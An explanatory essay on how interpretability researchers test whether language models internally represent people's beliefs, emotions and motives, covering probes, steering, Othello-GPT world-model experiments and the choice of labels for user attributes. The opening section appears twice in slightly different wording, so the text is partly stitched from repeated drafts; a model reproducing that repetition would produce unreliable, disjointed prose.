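# Testing whether language models internally represent social and psychological variables

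## What it means for a language model to represent a person's state

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, written mostly by people, and then usually train it further to answer questions as a chat assistant. Predicting human writing well often means predicting what people will say and do, which depends on what they believe, want and feel. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such programs, ask whether a model estimates these things internally as it processes text. They look for social or psychological variables, which are properties of a person or relationship that a text may reveal only indirectly, such as a belief, an emotion, a trait, a motive or a social position.

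*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) includes a test message whose writer says that someone is trying to break into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, then asks what to do. The message contains no word for fear. Suppose a model answers as one would answer a frightened person, giving the emergency number first, then short instructions, and some reassurance at the end.

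One possible explanation is that the model uses the situation to compute an internal quantity that represents the writer's fear, and the reply depends on that quantity. Another is that phrases about break-ins and dying phones tend to come before urgent, soothing replies in the training text, and the model reproduces that link without estimating how anyone feels.

Good answers alone are not enough to tell the two apart. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) points out that a long enough look-up table of inputs and outputs could compute any finite function that a system computes by processing representations. Testing unfamiliar inputs helps somewhat, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. But a fuzzy table can handle some inputs it doesn't contain. A translation program with no entry for "kitty" might still return *chaton*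 because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program does have representations, namely of letter pairs. I think this is right, but for people's states the question then becomes what the model represents. A model that groups the break-in message with other alarming messages by their vocabulary is representing vocabulary rather than the person's state.

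## What it means for a language model to represent a person's state

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of human writing, then usually train it further to answer questions as a chat assistant. Predicting human writing well often means predicting what people will say and do, which depends on what they believe, want and feel. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, ask whether a model internally estimates these things as it processes a text. They look for social or psychological variables, meaning properties of a person or relationship that a text may reveal only indirectly, such as a belief, an emotion, a trait, a motive or a social position.

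*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) includes a test message whose writer says that someone is trying to break into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, then asks what to do. The message contains no word for fear. Suppose a model answers as one would answer a frightened person, giving the emergency number first, then short instructions, then reassurance.

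A language model might give an urgent, soothing reply to a message about a break-in and a dying phone for either of two reasons. The model may compute an internal quantity from the situation that represents the writer's fear, and the reply may depend on that quantity. Or such phrases may tend to come before urgent, soothing replies in the training text, and the model may reproduce that link without estimating how the writer feels.

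Good answers alone do not show whether a model represents a person's state. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) points out that a long enough look-up table could compute any finite function that a system computes by processing representations. Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps somewhat, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. But a look-up table can also match inputs approximately. A translation program that has never met the word "kitty" might match its letter pairs with those of "kitten" and return *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program does have representations, namely of letter pairs. That seems right, so the question for people's states becomes what the model represents. A model that groups the break-in message with other alarming messages by their vocabulary is representing vocabulary rather than the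 person's state.

Psychological tests have the same problem. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute over false-belief stories, in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on such stories. Critics answered that the published stories were probably in its training data. Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman changed a classic story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed the bag held chocolate. Pi and colleagues then found that many of these errors went away when the story stated what transparency implies. All of these results can be explained either by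 models representing beliefs or by models relying on patterns in their training data, and higher scores from newer models would not change that. This is why researchers are interested in examining models' internal representations.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, then passes the vectors through many successive layers of computation. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the sport and animal meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. Information only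 flows forwards, so the vector at "apartment" contains nothing about a dying phone that the writer mentions afterwards. The model uses the last token's vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Much of the research concerns the activations in the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In real models, this vector has thousands of entries.

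With three entries the arithmetic fits on one line. Take (0.5, −1, 2) as a direction for fear, and let the activations at the end of the break-in message be (2, 1, 1.5). Multiplying matching entries and adding up gives the dot product:

0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 3

A message about a dentist's opening hours might give activations of (2, 3, 0.5), for which the dot product is −1. With a threshold of 1, only the break-in message counts as frightened.

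A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a variable from a model's activations, without access to the text itself. They run many labelled texts through the model, adjust the probe's direction and threshold until its predictions fit the labels, and then test it on new texts.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding it to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Adding the fear direction to the dentist message gives (2.5, 2, 2.5) and raises the probe's score from −1 to 4.25. That increase follows arithmetically from the addition, so it is not evidence about how the model behaves. The test is whether the model now answers a question about opening hours as if the person asking were afraid.

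### Whose state, and in what sense

When a fear probe gives a high score on a passage, the score might reflect the state of a character, the author, the user or the assistant, or only the passage's topic. For example, an editor might paste a page of a thriller into a chat window and ask the assistant to shorten it by noon. On the page, a character called Mara is terrified when she hears a window break downstairs. The novelist wanted suspense and may have been quite calm. The editor, who is the user, is in a hurry, and the assistant's reply should be quick and polite.

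The author, the only character and the user are the same person in the break-in message. A probe that works on such messages could be tracking any of those roles, so it may or may not be detecting a user model, which is a language model's internal estimate of who it is talking to.

The assistant is the least familiar of the four. Developers train the network to write one side of a dialogue in a consistent persona, which Sofroniew and colleagues compare to an author writing a character in a novel. The network is therefore distinct from the persona, and it may contain an estimate of the persona's state just as it may contain one of Mara's.

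Representing a state is also different from having it. A hospital chart can record a fever without having one. Nobody would think the model has Mara's state just because it represents it, but this mistake is easy to make about the assistant, which talks in the first person. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein separate two ingredients of having beliefs and desires, internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions. Consciousness is a separate question from both. Evidence from probes and steering bears mainly on representation, so someone can accept all of it and still doubt that a model feels anything.

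### Two claims from 2022

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) states the idea as two claims. First, while predicting the next word, models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents it mentions. Second, these representations causally affect the model's predictions, and so influence the generated text much as a person's state influences what the person says. In a chat, the user is the author of the earlier turns and the assistant is the author of the next one, so the claims extend naturally to the user and the assistant.

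A language model that infers what sort of author wrote a text will better predict how the text continues. For example, if a text has just asserted that rutabagas are sentient, the most likely continuation draws on other things such an author would believe, even if those beliefs are rare in the training data as a whole.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A. Another third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If A and B are equally large and share nothing, about 2% of articles are still ambiguous after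 five propositions, so this is close to the highest accuracy possible. To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to its average over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time, compared with 31% when he left the starting state unchanged.

The evidence from real text is more uneven. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single neuron whose value predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. Holding the neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaint. That supports both claims for one simple attitude. Andreas's evidence for desires is an experiment with prompts. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor who wanted to be truthful, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38%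 to 58%. But the experiment changed the input and observed the output, and word associations could produce the same result. Andreas describes the findings as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

### When a pattern counts as a representation

In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation, but philosophers require more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

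Information has a standard measure. Write Z for the property, say whether the writer is frightened, and h for the activations. Then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activations are known. If half of all writers are frightened, H(Z) is 1 bit; if the activations leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, they carry 0.8 bits. A successful probe guarantees that the information is at least a certain size. A failed probe guarantees nothing, since a better one might have succeeded.

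However, activations carry a great deal of information about the input, including its words, so a probe can succeed by making its own inference from them. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, that recovers the list of moves and works out the board position itself. A fear probe could similarly detect a trace of "break into" in the activations, having learned from its training labels that such words are associated with frightened writers. Its success would not show that the model had inferred the writer's fear.

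So the model must also use the information. To test this, Harding proposes removing the information about one property while leaving information about other properties roughly intact. If the model used the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". For example, if a model is 99% confident in "is" after "the man with the children", erasing its information about singular and plural should leave it split about evenly between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not show that the model had used information about number. Similarly, erasing information about fear should make the reply to the break-in message less suited to a frightened person. If the reply turns into nonsense, the researchers have only damaged the model.

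Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should require that misrepresentation be possible. Harding includes this criterion because misrepresentation explains failures. If activations misrepresent a property, correcting them should improve the output. Yetman leaves it out because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly still works for a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map misleads someone who holds it upside down. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find the criterion redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. Errors are useful to an experimenter whether or not they belong in the definition. When a user jokes about being terrified and the activations register real fear,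 the model's estimate differs from the user's actual state, and the experimenter can see which of them the reply follows.

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for identifying what a model itself treats as true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means that rewording a sentence should not change the result, and negating it should reverse the result. In their earlier work, probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy fell to 40–60% when the statements included negations. Uniformity means that the same direction should work across topics. Coherence and uniformity also apply, with little change, to representations of a person's state. A fear direction should respond differently to "I'm scared" and "I'm not scared at all", and it should work for fear of an exam as well as fear of a burglary. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters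 of degree, and Harding says the same of the experimental support for any claim about representation.

For a person's state, the conditions come down to five things that a test has to show:

1. The variable has a clear definition, including whose state it is, and labels that do more than repeat the wording of the text.
2. A probe predicts the variable from activations on fresh texts, and does so better than a predictor that sees only surface features of the text.
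3. The probe's output follows the person's state when the wording, the topic or the facts of the situation vary independently of it.
4. Changing the activations changes what the model writes as a change in that state would, and changes little else.
5. Where the model's estimate of the person is wrong, its output follows the estimate.

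## Why a board game can be probed and human motivation is harder

Researchers have carried out most of this test for the board of the game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then looked for a representation of the board inside it. The experiment worked unusually well, but most of the reasons it did don't apply when the variable is a person's motive.

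### From a list of moves to a board

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes color. For example, Black can open at E3, which traps the white disc at E4 against the black disc at E5 and turns it black. White can answer at D3, which turns the disc at D4 white. The written record of this game is just "E3, D3", so a reader has to work out the color of E4 from the moves.

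Li and colleagues had a program play 20 million games of Othello by choosing legal moves at random. They encoded each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next token. The training data did not include the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

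Memorizing games can't explain this result, because Othello has far too many possible games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that never opened at C5, one of the four possible openings, and it still made illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

Legal moves are only behavior, however, so Li and colleagues also used probes. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a classifier to label the square black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only multiply and add as in the fear example, were wrong on about 20% of squares at best, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate of similar probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of computation had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network, compared with 26.2% on the untrained one.

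In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was not impressed at first, raises the same worry as Goldstein and Levinstein, that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from the move list. Probes did badly on the untrained network's activations, even though these also preserve some information about the moves. This partly answers the worry, but training might have made the move list easier to decode.

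Li and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence. They took an unfinished game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different color. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. They then counted an error for each move the network rated as likely that was illegal on the edited board, and for each legal move it left out. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's original predictions against the edited board.

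Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. With the edit, the network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, against 2.59 without it. This is probably the most convincing result in the experiment. Since no legal sequence of moves leads to such a board, the network could not have been matching the edited activations to a familiar sequence.

### Coding a square as "mine" or "yours"

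Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for why the linear probes failed. The probes' labels recorded whether each disc was black or white, but the network tracks whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc at E5 is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later, although it is still black.

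A little arithmetic shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a linear probe calculates the score

am + bt + c

and reports black when the score is above zero. A black disc can occur with m = t = 1 or with m = t = −1, and those two scores add up to 2c. A white disc can occur with m = 1 and t = −1 or the other way round, and those two scores also add up to 2c. The probe would need 2c to be above zero for the black discs and no higher than zero for the white ones, so no choice of a, b and c works. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which would explain why it succeeded.

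When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could also edit the network more simply, by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer, as in steering, instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits. The linear result made Mitchell rethink her position, and she and some collaborators then tried to refute the result but failed.

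A probe may therefore fail because of the researcher's labels rather than the network. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and it could easily arise with people. In a transcript of a quarrel between Anna and Ben, a network might represent whether the current speaker is angry and whether the other person is. A linear probe for "Anna is angry" would then have the same problem as a linear probe for black discs, because Anna is the current speaker in only some of the turns. A researcher could report that the network doesn't represent Anna's anger when it does so relative to who is speaking.

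A researcher who tries hundreds of codings will probably find one that fits by luck, so a coding found this way needs to work on new texts and in edits, as "mine" and "yours" did.

### What the game supplies

Othello made all of this possible by supplying five things:

1. The state is finite. Each of the 64 squares has one of three values, which gives fewer than 10³¹ boards.
2. The rules are exact. A short program can compute the board after any move, and the legal moves on any board.
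3. The input fixes the state. Every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so a perfect probe would score 100%.
4. Labeled data are unlimited. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training their probes, and nobody had to label a square by hand.
5. Every edit has a known correct response. If a researcher turns E4 white, the rules determine which moves should become legal, even on a board that no game could produce.

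The board also captures everything about the earlier moves that affects which moves are legal next. A researcher who finds the board in a model has therefore found all the information needed to predict legal moves perfectly. Kenneth Li makes this point in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), and adds that for real language models, people know at best a small fraction of the corresponding world.

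Li's article compares Othello-GPT to a crow that listens at a window while two friends play, and lays out seeds in the pattern of the board. Li mentions that the crow may be missing other things, such as the fact that one friend once made bad moves on purpose to cheer up the other. Suppose this player gives away a corner, which is usually a mistake. The list of moves and the board would be the same whether the player was careless or kind, so the moves don't determine the player's motive.

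### The same requirements for a motive

A square on the board is black, white or empty, but there is no agreed list of human motives. The friend who lost on purpose may have wanted to comfort the other player or to avoid an awkward evening. Psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether these are two motives or two descriptions of one, and a network might divide motives in yet another way. The trouble with "black" and "mine" arose because a square could be coded in two ways, and there is no obvious limit to the number of ways motives could be coded.

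Human motivation also lacks labels that are certain to be correct. A program can compute the color of E4 but not a player's motive for losing a game. A researcher can ask the player, who may have forgotten the motive, may prefer to hide it, or may never have been clear about it. A researcher can also ask other people to judge the motive from the text, but their answers measure readers' impressions, which are a different variable. If one label in ten were wrong, a probe that tracked the true motive perfectly would score only 90%, and researchers could not tell from the score that the labels were at fault.

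A square on the board has exactly one value at a time, and it changes only when somebody moves. Motives can be mixed, and they can change without a corresponding move. For example, a player can want to lose for a friend's sake and still be annoyed about losing, and the balance between the two can shift halfway through the game. Because a network computes new activations at every token, a probe could follow that shift. But if the researcher has only one label for the whole game, a probe that follows it correctly will look wrong for part of the text.

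The wording of a passage about a person can also reveal the motive a probe is meant to detect. Othello-GPT's 60 tokens include no word for black, white or flipped, but people write things like "I let her win because she'd had a terrible week". A probe could pick up on "let her win" just as it could on "break into". Othello has a mild version of this problem. Outside the center, a square is empty exactly when its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves, so a text-only baseline, meaning a predictor that sees only surface features of the input, can tell which squares are empty. Only the colors require more than checking which names have appeared. In a passage about a person, it is much harder to separate what the wording states from what a reader has to infer.

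When the wording doesn't reveal the motive, the other evidence in the text often doesn't settle it either. This limits any reader, and a simple case shows that the limit can be large.

### One choice with two explanations

A person chooses between two cafés, A and B. They prefer one of them, and believe either that B is open or that it is closed. Everyone knows that A is open. The four combinations of preference and belief are equally likely, and the person goes to the café they prefer unless they believe it is closed.

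| Prefers | Believes B is | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| A | open | A |
| A | closed | A |
| B | open | B |
| B | closed | A |

Suppose a story reports that the person went to A. It is tempting to conclude that they prefer A. But three of the four combinations lead to A, and in one of those three the person would rather have gone to B. People who prefer A make up half of all cases, and visits to A make up three quarters, so

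P(prefers A | goes to A) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3

A visit to B, by contrast, settles both questions, since only someone who prefers B and believes it is open goes there.

The best possible strategy for guessing the preference is to name the café that the person went to. It is right two thirds of the time after a visit to A and always right after a visit to B, so its overall accuracy is

(3/4) × (2/3) + (1/4) × 1 = 3/4

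This is the ceiling, the best score that any reader of the full input could reach. A probe that scores 75% on these stories has extracted everything they contain about the preference, although the same score would be a failure on the Othello board, where the ceiling is 100%. A score of 95% on these stories would be suspicious, because something in the wording must be revealing the preference. The visit removes about 0.31 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the preference.

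Observing more visits doesn't help if the preference and the belief stay the same. Someone who goes to A once will go to A every day, and after a hundred visits the probability is still 2/3. The two explanations lead to different behavior only when something changes, for instance when the person walks past B and sees customers inside. They should then switch to B if they prefer it and keep going to A otherwise. If a network's training text contained few moments like this, training would do little to make it represent preference and belief separately, because the network could predict nearly every visit from a single quantity, such as "tends to go to A".

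The café example also shows why edits are harder to judge for people than for discs. Suppose a researcher has found a direction for preference and uses it to change the person's represented preference from A to B. The network's prediction should then switch to B if it represents the person as believing that B is open, but stay at A if it represents them as believing that B is closed. If the prediction doesn't change, the researcher can't tell whether the edit failed or the network responded correctly, unless the story also makes clear what the person believes. Even this example assumes only two cafés and a strict rule of choice. Real people sometimes go to the café they like less because they feel like a change, so there is no exact list of correct responses to compare with.

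### How well networks really know their games

Even in Othello, the probes and edits don't show how the model computes the board, though they give good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which students in a training program that Nanda created looked for the answer in individual neurons. They found many rules, each about a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should count as "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

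Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board after every move, as a human player would, because a 60-move game would take as many layers as moves, and the network has eight. They also found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, many of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway, so the network may be able to identify legal moves without first computing the board. Yet editing the network's internal board in such positions still changed the moves as it should, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without an edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of computing legal moves.

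Mitchell concludes that the board representation affects the network's moves but may not be abstract. A person who knows Othello could immediately play on a 10×10 board, but a network that relies on a collection of rules about particular squares could not easily adapt. A network with a similar collection of rules for fear would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard. It could pass a probing test on familiar topics but fail on a fear that its training text rarely mentions.

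Legal moves are also easy to overrate as evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board. Similarly, a chat assistant that gave everyone the same polite, sympathetic reply might look perceptive.

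Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the lists lead to different boards, the network should find continuations that are legal on one board and illegal on the other, which they call distinction. Similarly, in the café example, someone who prefers A and someone who wrongly believes B is closed both go to A today, and they act differently only after seeing customers in B.

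Othello-GPT passed these tests when it was trained on random games, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, where 1 is perfect. So whatever mixture of local rules it uses adds up to something very close to the real game. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on about 110,000 games from human championships. That version normally makes legal moves about 95% of the time, but it scored 0.00 on compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten with another legal move at random, the championship version completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games.

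This contrast matters for research on people because human writing is more like championship play than like random moves. Writers have purposes, and they produce some combinations of belief, feeling and action far more often than others. But the championship version also had far fewer games to learn from, so some of its trouble may come from a shortage of games rather than from the players' purposes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the amount of data greatly affected the results. One of them, GPT-2, made illegal moves 26.8% of the time after training on 20,000 random games and less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set.

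Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as stronger evidence that such models learn the board. A linear map closely aligned the internal representations of different models, which suggests that the models had learned something in common. That could be the board, though models that had learned the same local rules might also agree. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6%, even after training on all the random games.

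A probe can also succeed on a network whose picture of the world is badly distorted. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network found the shortest route 97% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations with 91% accuracy, but its compression score was only 0.10. A probe on another network, trained on random routes, was 99% accurate, yet the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from that network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. These faults affected navigation. When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to take a valid detour at just 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds.

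In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games, the best of which made legal moves 99.98% of the time on test games. To look for failures, they then had each network play against an opponent that always chose the legal move that maximized the network's probability of making some particular illegal reply. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game against this opponent. A network trained on 16 million human games did better, failing in about 39% of games that began from openings in its training data, but it failed in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

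Balogh and Jelasity's probes also gave a less encouraging result than the Othello ones. Balogh and Jelasity had another opponent choose moves that would make a linear probe misread the chess board. In the networks with the most training data, 81% to 98% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the probe's board, so the networks made moves that the board in their activations ruled out. The researchers conclude that in most of these networks the board that a probe finds plays no causal role in the next move. But their probes read only the last layer, and a network might already have finished using the board by then.

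### What this implies for larger domains

These networks were small and were trained only on moves or directions, so their failures don't carry over directly to large language models, which learn from far more varied text. But the experiments show that a network's representation can be patchy even when the network behaves very well and a probe performs very well. The weaknesses appeared only when researchers tested the networks on unusual histories. A similar test of how a model represents people would use combinations that training text rarely contains, such as a character frightened by good news.

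The best of these tests have requirements that human motivation doesn't meet. To measure compression, Vafa and colleagues had to know that two lists of moves lead to exactly the same board, but nobody can say when two life stories leave people with exactly the same motives. Their definitions apply only to worlds with a finite number of states and known rules, a restriction they name as their main limitation.

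Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, describe a similar limit. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting position. They scored each answer by sampling four-move continuations from the model's position and checking whether these were legal in the real one. The share of legal continuations fell from about 60% after 5 moves to 1.5% after 50, even though the model's own next move was still almost always legal. This method works without access to activations, but it requires rules that a computer can run and accurate labels for the true state, which Harang and colleagues say may not exist in more open-ended domains.

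One reply is that a domain without limits can still contain small, well-defined variables. Human motivation as a whole has no finite list of states, but "believes that B is open" has only two values, and a false-belief story can settle which one is true of a character. Researchers can write many such stories, vary them one detail at a time, and know what the character believes in each. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models represent other small variables, including colors, directions and simple true-or-false facts. Researchers can also plant a variable in the training text so that they know its true value at every token, much as Andreas did with the contributors to his imaginary encyclopedia.

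I think this reply is right, and it is why research on people's states can make progress at all. But it narrows what a positive result means. A probe that tracks whether characters believe a café is open is evidence only about that belief in that kind of story. Testing whether the same direction works for beliefs about other people's intentions takes another experiment, and testing whether the network represents what anyone wants takes a third.

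## Choosing the variable and obtaining labels

To train a probe, researchers need a variable for it to predict and texts labeled with the correct value of that variable. For Othello, a short program supplied the labels. For a person's state, researchers have to choose both the variable and the source of the labels, and these choices affect what any later result can mean.

### From a loose notion to a variable

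Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model represents the user as anxious. The variable must specify whose anxiety it refers to, because the frightened person in a message may not be the user. It may be a character, such as Mara in the thriller.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote texts to train probes for a user's gender, race and wealth. Each message in which a user disclosed these attributes also mentioned someone who differed from the user, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that reacted to "rich" anywhere in the message would get this user's wealth wrong.

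The variable can also describe a person who wrote many texts. A year of posts could show that someone is an anxious person, while a single post may show only that they had a bad day. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of representing documents and the people who wrote them.

The variable also needs a set of values. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues use six values for a user's emotional state: neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. Anxious isn't one of them, so an anxious user would probably be labeled stressed, as would a user who is merely busy.

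Researchers can also separate attributes that a model represents similarly. Holmov and colleagues treated harmful intent, distrust of AI, intolerance of AI errors and a hostile manner as four attributes. In the three models they studied, the directions for these attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means two directions are identical. A researcher who tested only one of the four could easily give its direction too specific a name.

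Finally, the variable needs a time span. Holmov and colleagues ask about the user's emotional "state" in one question and their "emotional baseline" in another, then average the answers, although a usually calm person having an awful afternoon should get a different answer to each. A usable definition of anxiety might be "whether the user, and not anyone they mention, is calm, uneasy or very anxious while writing the latest message". Psychologists could object to the three levels, but two people could use this definition to label the same message and compare their answers.

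### Where labels come from

Labels for a variable like this can come from four places, each with its own typical error.

| Source | How it would work for anxiety | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Researchers write messages from users who say or imply that they are anxious | The label repeats the wording, so a probe can learn the wording |
| Self-report | Users rate their own anxiety | People misjudge or hide it, and the chat may contain no sign of it |
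| Outside raters | People or another AI model read the chat and rate it | The label records how the user comes across, including the raters' stereotypes |
| The model's behavior | Researchers infer from the model's answers what it assumed | The question can sway the answer, and the model may have no stable assumption |

Labels taken from the text are easy to obtain and tend to produce high scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which users disclosed personal attributes. Their probes reached an AUC above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models they tested, but the users had stated outright whether they were rich or poor. For wealth, the AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random rich user above a random poor one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

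Holmov and colleagues tested such probes on ordinary chats. They trained the probes on messages that opened with a statement such as "I don't have much money" and then moved on to an unrelated task. On similar messages, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, averaged so that rare values counted as much as common ones. On natural conversations, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, while guessing would score about 0.34. Some of this drop may be due to a change in the kind of label, because the labels for the natural conversations came from the model's own statements about the user.

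Outside raters' judgments can show which cultural associations a model has learned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, such as boxing and opera, on scales of gender, race and class. They then gave models messages from users who mentioned these items. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the probes ordered pairs of items the same way as the raters 80.3% of the time for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. The raters never saw any users, so this agreement is evidence that the model has learned American stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular user.

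### The truth about a person or the model's assumption

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro because it assumes the user is French. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, use this example to separate a user's actual attribute from what the model assumes. If the user is a tourist from Brazil, a probe for the actual attribute should output Brazil, and a probe for the model's assumption should output France.

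Someone who wants to learn about the model needs labels for what it assumes about the user, because that assumption is what would affect the reply. Labels for users' true attributes are suited to learning about the users themselves, but training a probe on them penalizes it for correctly reading the model's assumption whenever that assumption is wrong.

The penalty can be large. Take a variable with two values, and suppose the model's assumption is right for 60% of users. A probe reads that assumption correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. The probe's output matches the truth when the model and the probe are both right or both wrong:

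0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A researcher who compared this probe's predictions only with the truth would find 58% agreement and might conclude that the model represents almost nothing about its users, even though the probe very accurately recovers what the model represents.

### How Transluce measured what a model assumes

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce infer what a model assumes about a user from its answers to follow-up questions, and they call such an assumption a revealed belief. For example, they might ask where to renew a driver's license. If the model names a renewal center in Tokyo, it is assuming that the user lives there. To test for assumptions about gender, they might ask what to wear to a friend's wedding.

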